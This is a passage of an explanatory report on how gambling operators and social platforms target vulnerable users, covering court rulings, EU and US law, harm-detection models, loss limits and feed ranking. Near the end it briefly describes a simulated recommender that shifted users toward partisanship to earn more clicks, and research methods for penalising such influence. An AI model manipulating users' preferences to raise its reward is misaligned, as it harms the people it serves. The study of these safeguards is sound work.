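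In January 2025 the trial judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, ruled that this wasn't valid consent. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports that she considered what RTM had understood, how freely he had decided, and how well the company could prove both. She found that his gambling problem had impaired his decisions about marketing. She stressed that the ruling applied only to his circumstances and the period in question.

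The Court of Appeal rejected her approach in April 2026. It held that the test of consent is objective. A company must prove that the customer did something that signaled agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court judges this from the company's communications with the customer and its general relationship with its customers, not from what was in the customer's mind. The Court of Appeal reasoned that otherwise no company could be sure that anyone's consent was valid.

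Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had proposed a compromise under which a customer's vulnerability could matter if the company knew or should have known about it. The court also rejected this as unworkable and inconsistent with the wording of the law. It sent the case back to the High Court, which still has to decide RTM's other claims, including that the company used his data unfairly. The Supreme Court has since agreed to hear part of his appeal.

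Companies can apply an objective test, but it protects people least when they most want the thing that harms them. Suppose the hypothetical casino has 1,000 customers, 50 of them problem gamblers, and sends bonuses only to those who tick a box. If 30% of ordinary customers and 80% of problem gamblers tick it, 285 ordinary customers and 40 problem gamblers will sign up. The box keeps ten problem gamblers off the list, but their share of recipients rises from 5% to 12%. Since May 2025, Britain has required gambling companies to get separate consent for each type of product and each channel, such as email or text. That should reduce unwanted messages, but someone who craves the messages can still consent to all of them.

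Fairness may offer a better route. Lord Justice Warby suggested that using someone's data could be unfair if the company knew or should have known that something had compromised the person's ability to choose. Sky Betting's lawyers had also accepted that a gambling company can't claim a legitimate interest in marketing to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies that detect signs of vulnerability to document their response, because doing nothing could be a problem.

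It is hard to prove what a company should have known. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a negligence claim against Betfair by Ann-Marie Ashton, whose husband Luke had a gambling addiction and took his own life in 2021. She argued that the company had failed to recognize and respond to his gambling. A lawyer at Wiggin, the firm that represented Sky Betting against RTM, said the ruling matters mainly because it narrows when an operator can be held to have known about a customer's disorder (Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*). The court also refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care that customers could sue over (Tupikova (2026), in *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*).

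If a company is liable only for harm it knew about, it may face less legal risk with a poor model for detecting harm than with a good one. A "should have known" standard is meant to prevent this, but it requires a customer to show that a reasonable company would have detected the problem, and the company holds the records the customer would need.

Regulators have enforced consent rules only mildly against Sky Betting. In September 2024 the Information Commissioner reprimanded the company, but did not fine it, for allowing about 40 advertising cookies on its website without valid consent. The company does not seem to have used cookies for RTM's emails, so stricter cookie rules might not have stopped any of them.

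### What European law requires someone to prove

The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning the practice directly. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

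Because an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone intended the exploitation. That makes the ban suitable, in principle, for systems that find vulnerable people through proxies. But the regulator still has several things to prove. In the case of the casino's $20 bonus, it would have to show that:

- the system choosing the recipients counts as AI, which an uplift model probably does but a simple rule written by an employee probably does not;
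- the recipients' weakness comes from one of the listed causes;
- the bonus substantially changed how they gambled, beyond what ordinary advertising does;
- significant harm was at least reasonably likely to follow.

The second requirement leaves out many of the people discussed here. Addiction isn't on the list, although a severe and lasting case might count as a disability. Under the European Commission's guidelines, being deeply in debt can count as a relevant economic situation, but loneliness in itself doesn't qualify, since anyone can be lonely. The ban also doesn't protect a healthy, solvent customer who wrongly expects to cancel a subscription. The third requirement may be the hardest for outsiders to prove, because the best evidence is the company's own comparison of customers who did and didn't get the bonus.

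No fines under this ban are publicly known, so no one can yet measure its effect. It may have deterred some companies, but that would be visible only in their internal decisions.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. The ban has covered the largest platforms since August 2023 and most others since February 2024. This narrow rule is easier to apply because a regulator doesn't have to prove that the child was vulnerable, that the advertisement worked or that it did any harm.

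The rule against showing minors profiled advertisements defines advertisements too narrowly to cover all personalized marketing. Sara Solarova and colleagues audited TikTok in 2026 with test accounts posing as minors and adults. TikTok appeared to comply with the rule, since it kept profiled formal advertisements away from the minors' accounts. But it still closely matched other promotional videos, such as influencers recommending products, to those accounts' interests.

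In April 2024 the European Commission also used the Act to open a case over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users in France and Spain points for watching videos and liking posts, which they could exchange for gift cards. TikTok withdrew the rewards program from the EU, and that commitment became binding in August. Enforcement clearly ended this practice, in less than four months. But the program was new, and TikTok gave up far less by dropping it than it would by changing its main feed. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that features of the main app, including infinite scroll and its highly personalized recommendations, also broke the law. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for problems with transparency and misleading design rather than addictive feeds or advertising to minors.

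The proposed Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill some of the gaps. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on addictive design, loot boxes, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and personalization that takes advantage of vulnerable consumers. It planned to publish a proposal in late 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year, so the act would not affect customers soon.

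### American rules on feeds for minors

New York and California passed laws in 2024 against "addictive feeds" for minors. The details differ, but both bar platforms from using a child's data to rank the posts that child sees unless a parent agrees. Children can still search and see posts from accounts they follow. The laws apply to every minor, so a platform can't defend itself by saying it didn't know a particular teenager was unwell.

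New York's and California's feed laws have both been slow to take effect. New York's law applies 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She proposed a draft in September 2025. Technology companies challenged California's law as a restriction on speech, and a federal appeals court let most of it stand the same month. Until January 2027, California's restriction covers only users whom a platform actually knows to be minors. After that, platforms will have to take steps to establish users' ages. No penalties under either state's feed rules are publicly known.

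The best evidence of what such laws might do comes from experiments on adults during the 2020 election. Facebook and Instagram users who were given a chronological feed spent much less time on those platforms, but they spent some of that time on other apps instead. Instagram users, for example, used TikTok and YouTube more. A state law would cover those apps too, which should limit this switching, but teenagers could still enter a false age or move to a service the law doesn't cover.

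The default could matter as much as the restriction itself. Meta's settlement with the states lets teenagers choose a feed that isn't personalized, but those most drawn to the personalized feed may be the least likely to switch. The New York and California laws make the non-personalized feed the default, and changing it requires a parent's permission. Neither law protects adults, including those with eating disorders.

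## Which changes to objectives and offers have reduced harm?

A casino can add a harm check without rebuilding the model that chooses who gets a bonus. In the earlier example, an uplift model chose 100 customers for a $20 bonus, 40 of them compulsive gamblers. The casino could keep that model and withhold the bonus from everyone on the list whom a harm model flags.

| | Compulsive gamblers | Other customers | Casino's gain |
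|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the uplift model | 40 | 60 | $3,700 |
| Removed by the harm check | 30 | 6 | $2,970 |
| Still get the bonus | 10 | 54 | $730 |

The harm model works well here, since 30 of its 36 flags are correct, and it spares those 30 people $3,600 in extra losses. But it costs the casino 80% of its profit from the bonus. That cost comes entirely from the correct flags. The six false alarms save the casino money, because it loses $5 on every bonus it sends to an ordinary customer. A more accurate model would therefore cost the casino even more. If it removed all 40 compulsive gamblers and nobody else, the casino would lose $300 on the remaining bonuses and might as well cancel them.

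A manager judged on this month's revenue therefore has a reason to shelve a harm model because it works. DraftKings, however, said it shelved its own models because they weren't evidence-based. Over a longer period, the check could save money. If giving compulsive gamblers the bonus costs the casino an average of $225 each in later revenue because it drives some of them away, every correct flag leaves the casino $125 better off.

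The casino could instead account for harm in the objective, for example by subtracting $50 from the expected revenue for each customer the model flags. But it would still send the bonus to compulsive gamblers, because they bring in $100 each. A firm limit of the kind Zhou and colleagues recommend, such as a rule against sending bonuses to flagged customers, avoids this problem.

### How well harm models work

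The accountancy firm PwC (2017) matched about 10,000 British customers' answers to a problem gambling questionnaire with their account records at four large online operators. PwC concluded that the industry could accurately detect problem gamblers using data it already held.

Later results are more modest. Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*. According to a research summary by Heirene and colleagues, their models identified 65% to 76% of high-risk customers and correctly classified 71% to 84% of the rest as not high-risk. Only a third to a half of the customers the models flagged were high-risk. Thirty days of account records worked about as well as six months, so a company could start checking customers soon after they join.

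The model's predictions improved when it included customers' survey answers about how many betting accounts they had and how satisfied they were with their gambling. Its chance of ranking a random high-risk customer above a random lower-risk one rose from about 75% to 85%. The satisfaction question comes close to asking for the customer's considered judgment, which betting records don't contain.

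*Using Machine‑Learning Algorithms to Predict Self‑Reported Problem Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) reports weaker results from 963 customers of a North American site. The best-balanced model found 52% of the problem gamblers, but only 23% of the customers it flagged were problem gamblers. Another model classified 83% of customers correctly but found just 3% of the problem gamblers. About 83% of the customers weren't problem gamblers, so a model that flagged nobody would have been about as accurate. A company could therefore claim 83% accuracy for a harm model that misses nearly all problem gamblers.

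The share of correct flags also depends on which customers the company checks. Suppose a model flags 70% of compulsive gamblers and clears 80% of other customers, rates within the range Heirene and colleagues found.

| Whom the casino checks | Compulsive gamblers flagged | Others flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 customers, 50 of them compulsive | 35 | 190 | 16% |
| The 100 chosen for a bonus, 40 of them compulsive | 28 | 12 | 70% |

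The same model's flags are far more reliable on the bonus list. On a real list they would probably be somewhat less reliable, because the uplift model picks ordinary customers who behave like compulsive ones.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct flag. Many early models predicted which customers would bar themselves from gambling. But *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* cites a study in which about half the people who took a six-month break had opened their accounts in the week before, and notes that many problem gamblers never bar themselves. Questionnaires are a better measure, but they don't provide a diagnosis. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review, found that studies of harm detection still rely on such proxies.

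Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers’ Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asked 107 Canadian online gamblers to rate hypothetical models for detecting gambling problems. On average, the models they considered ready for use caught about 74% of people with gambling problems and correctly cleared about 69% of other gamblers. Most published models fell short of that. The participants cared more about missing people with gambling problems than about false alarms. Murch and colleagues warn that a model can become less accurate as customers change, so companies need to keep retesting it.

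Even an accurate score does little to reduce harm if the company rarely acts on it. Five British operators, including Sky Betting, developed a scoring system based on nine warning signs, such as failed deposits and late-night gambling. When researchers applied it to records from the betting site bwin, fewer than 1% of customers on an average day scored high enough to trigger any intervention.

### Deleting data and changing what triggers an offer

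The hypothetical casino lost only $25 when it deleted the time of play from its marketing data, because it could identify the same people from their other habits. Auer and Griffiths found something similar with real customers. They predicted problem gambling first with all their measures and then without the amounts people had bet, deposited, won or lost. The second model did no worse, though the sample was too small to rule out a slight loss of accuracy. A company that deleted customers' losses from its records could evidently still find many problem gamblers by how often they deposited and how long they played.

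Deleting the data could backfire if the harm model needed it. A company would do better to keep the data for the harm check and compare how many offers it sends to flagged and unflagged customers who spend the same amount.

Companies can also change which events trigger an offer. Denmark doesn't allow bonuses based on inactivity, according to Greo Evidence Insights' *Loyalty and VIP programs and safer gambling*. An operator that follows this rule won't send a free bet to someone who has just deleted the app to try to quit, and it can do this without having to infer why the person stopped. But companies can replace one incentive with another. After Sweden limited operators to a single sign-up bonus of 100 kronor, Maria Casino began refunding 10% of customers' weekly losses, which gives customers who lose the most the most money to keep playing with.

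### Messages and phone calls

Gamblers tend to underestimate their spending, so several operators have tried telling them how much they spend. Auer and Griffiths review studies in which personal messages about rising spending, night-time play or loss chasing led people to gamble less. In a Norwegian study by Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, customers who received a reminder when they had lost 80% of the limit they had set themselves then spent less than those who got no reminder. Auer works for Neccton, which sells player-tracking software to gambling companies, so independent studies would be useful.

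General warnings are easier to ignore, as Joe Early's experience with DraftKings' responsible gambling messages suggests.

The best test of personal contact comes from Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. In *Reaching Out to Big Losers*, Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2020) describe a trial with 3,009 customers from the 10,000 who had lost the most in the previous year. The researchers matched customers in groups of three by age, sex and losses, then randomly assigned one in each group to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact. In calls that lasted six minutes on average, the callers told customers they were among the biggest losers, asked them to guess their losses for the year and offered to tell them the real figure. They also helped anyone who wanted to set a limit or take a break.

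Over the next year, expected losses fell 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the group that got neither. Expected losses are the amount staked multiplied by the share the company keeps on average, so luck doesn't affect them. People who have just gambled unusually heavily for a year often cut back anyway, which may explain the 7% fall in the group that got neither.

Staff reached only 633 of the 1,003 people they were meant to phone. The published chart leaves out groups in which the call or letter didn't get through, so a policy of trying to call everyone would probably have a smaller average effect than the chart shows. The trial also measured gambling only at Norsk Tipping, so it would have missed any bets that customers moved elsewhere. Even so, it is strong evidence that a short conversation can change heavy gamblers' behavior for a year. By the end of the call,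 58% of the heavy casino players were ready to change their habits, compared with 26% of the heavy lottery players.

The calls cost the company a lot of revenue. These customers had been losing about 5,500 kroner every four weeks on average, so the 23-point difference between the phone group and the group without contact amounts to nearly 1,300 kroner per customer every four weeks. The University of Bergen has registered a similar trial at Norway's horse-betting operator, *Effects of Proactive Call to Customers of Norsk Rikstoto*.

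### Norway's loss limits

*Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) reports that in 2016 Norsk Tipping became the first operator in the world to cap losses across all its games. Customers must choose a monthly loss limit of at most 20,000 kroner (about €1,700). Because a cap applies to everyone, it protects people whom a harm model would miss.

In June 2023, Norsk Tipping lowered the maximum monthly loss to 2,000 kroner for its youngest adult customers. SBC News (2023) reported that about 2,000 of its 30,000 customers under 20 had lost more than that in at least one month of the previous year, so the new cap would have affected roughly 7% of them. Lottery Daily's *Norsk Tipping lowers loss limits for young players* (2025) reports that the company later lowered the maximum for customers aged 20 to 24 as well.

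The number of Norwegians with a gambling problem halved to about 23,000 by the 2022 national survey, according to Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*. The timing of Norway's loss limits doesn't match this drop well. The main cap began three years before the previous survey, which was in 2019, and the cap for the youngest customers came after the 2022 survey. Only the extension of loss limits to horse betting, in 2021, came between the two surveys. Norway had also banned foreign gambling companies from advertising, which may explain some of the drop.

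*Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, conducted soon after the main cap took effect. Very few said they gambled with other companies after reaching their limit, though the survey could easily have missed people who had already left. Norwegians lost an estimated 1.9 billion kroner to offshore sites in 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore gambling*, but nobody knows how much of that the caps caused.

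Tørdal and colleagues followed 104,413 horse bettors for two years. Among those with limits of 12,001 to 20,000 kroner, an algorithm later classed 46% as having a moderate or high risk of gambling problems, compared with 2% of those with limits up to 5,000. A high limit could therefore give a company an early warning. But the difference doesn't show that low limits protect people, because heavy gamblers tend to choose high limits and the algorithm's ratings were partly based on changes in limits.

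*One size does not fit all* also points out that a single cap for everyone can be too high for poorer gamblers and too low for richer ones. Someone who takes home 30,000 kroner a month could lose two-thirds of it without reaching Norsk Tipping's maximum. Forrest and McHale describe a Dutch plan that would fix this by banning deposits above 30% of a customer's income. They also describe a German limit of €1,000 a month that covers all licensed online sports betting, so customers can't get around it by opening a second account.

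### Ranking feeds by more than engagement

A social media company can ask a sample of users whether particular posts were worth their time, train a model to predict everyone's answers, and add the prediction to its ranking formula. In the earlier example, an app gave a dieting video 20.3 points and a dog video 11, because a teenager lingered on dieting videos. Suppose the app adds 20 points times the chance that she would say the video was worth her time. If that chance is 70% for the dog video and 20% for the dieting video, the dog video ranks higher, with 25 points to 24.3.

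*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews such changes. It followed a workshop that included staff from seven platforms. Some of the platforms' experiments used quality ratings, which give a post the same score for every viewer.

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality ratings from a random group's feeds | Activity rose about 0.4% after a month but was lower after two years |
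| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks, then rose above the comparison group's by three months |
| Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts | Views of misinformation fell 12% in a 15-day test |
| Facebook added predicted dislikes to its ranking | Viral inflammatory posts fell 8% to 10% |

The first two experiments suggest that better content can eventually bring people back more often. But platforms typically test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and YouTube's change would have looked like a failure at that point. Longer tests would therefore help companies as well as users. Retention is a poor measure of harm, though, because people who can't stop scrolling also come back often.

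In their review, Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes rarely had a measurable effect on general wellbeing. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but wellbeing didn't change. Averages like these could miss a large benefit to a small group. Cunningham and colleagues also mention work on reducing "unhealthy" videos for the 5% of users who see the most of them, which is a better goal for protecting vulnerable people than improving the average feed.

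Predictions of users' survey answers are also fairly inaccurate. At one platform, they typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers, and several platforms found that accuracy varied by type of user and post. A model could predict most people's answers reasonably well and still be wrong about someone with an eating disorder.

Giving people a setting usually does little unless the company changes the default. When Meta let users hide like counts, 0.72% did, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. Switching everyone to a chronological feed can remove quality ratings along with engagement predictions. In the 2020 election experiment, the chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 70%.

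Other experiments have used people's stated goals. Poruz Khambatta and colleagues (2023) randomly gave 6,488 people recommendations based either on what they tended to choose or on what they ideally wanted to choose. Those whose recommendations matched their ideals clicked somewhat less but felt better off, and said they were more likely to use the service again. In their Twitter study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues found that ranking tweets by whether users said they wanted them would reduce angry and hostile political posts, but might also show people fewer posts from the opposing political side.

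Outside researchers can now run some of these tests without a platform's help. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Moving hostile political posts down the feed made people feel about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale. A similar extension could move dieting videos down the feeds of people recovering from eating disorders, who could then report whether it helped.

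### Penalizing changes in what users want

The next two methods address systems that gain by changing their users, like the simulated recommender that made people more partisan to get more clicks. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues proposed measuring how much a system shifts its users' preferences and subtracting that from its reward.

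In one approach, researchers first train a model on past behavior to estimate what users like and how their tastes would develop under a different recommender. They then choose a benchmark for acceptable change, such as how tastes would drift if the system didn't steer them. They train the recommender to increase engagement while penalizing it for moving users' tastes away from that benchmark.

Suppose gambling videos make up 20% of what a user wants to watch, and that share would rise to 22% in a month without steering. Feed A would raise it to 60% and get 60 hours of viewing, while feed B would raise it to 25% and get 50 hours. If the company subtracts half an hour for each percentage point above 22%, feed A scores 41 and feed B scores 48.5, so the company chooses B.

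Carroll and colleagues simulated recommenders that were penalized for shifting users' tastes away from how they would have developed without the system. These recommenders avoided manipulating users and still got engagement, but that baseline would be hard to determine for real people. The method may also fail people who are already addicted. If someone starts out wanting gambling videos all day, the penalty would discourage the system from helping them lose interest.

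### Giving no credit for influence

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt took a different approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They start by drawing a diagram of how an action leads to reward. A bonus can raise revenue directly, by causing some extra bets now, or indirectly, by making the customer into a heavier gambler. The designer marks the customer's state of mind as something the system shouldn't use as a means to an end. Training then counts only the revenue the system would have earned if that state had developed as it would have without the bonus:

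credit = E[revenue | offer, customer's state as if no offer] − E[revenue | no offer]

In the earlier example, the casino lost $5 when it sent a bonus to an ordinary customer, but one bonus in 100 created a compulsive gambler, which added an average of $12 per bonus in later revenue. A system that planned a year ahead would count a net gain of $7 and send the bonus. Under this method, the system would leave out the $12, count a loss of $5 and not send it.

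The system would still send bonuses to people who were already compulsive gamblers, because it earns $100 from each of them without having to change them. It could also change people by accident, since the method removes the reward for influencing people but adds no penalty for doing so. Carroll and colleagues' penalty also applies to accidental changes, if the user model predicts them.

Both papers tested their methods only in simulations, and no company has publicly said that it uses either one on real customers.

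### Which changes have the best evidence

The table ranks the changes from the strongest evidence that they reduce harm to the weakest.

| Change | Best evidence | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Phoning the heaviest losers | A randomized trial that measured losses for a year | The operator |
| Adding quality ratings and survey predictions to feeds | Company experiments that reduced harmful posts but rarely changed wellbeing | The platform, at least at first |
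| Personal feedback and reminders | Several studies of real customers' spending | The operator |
| Mandatory loss limits | A firm cap at one company, without a good comparison group | The operator, and heavy gamblers who can afford their losses |
| Harm checks on offers | Tests of the models, but apparently no published trial of withholding the offers | The operator, and wrongly flagged customers who miss a bonus |
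| Penalizing preference shifts or giving no credit for influence | Simulations | The company |
| Deleting sensitive data | Predictions that were about as good without it | Almost nobody |

A loss limit needs better evidence than a harm check because it can stop someone from doing something they enjoy and can afford. A customer wrongly flagged by a harm check loses only a bonus.

The best result comes from a state-owned company with a near-monopoly. A commercial operator that phoned the customers who lose the most would give up the same revenue, and might also drive some of them to a rival that didn't call.
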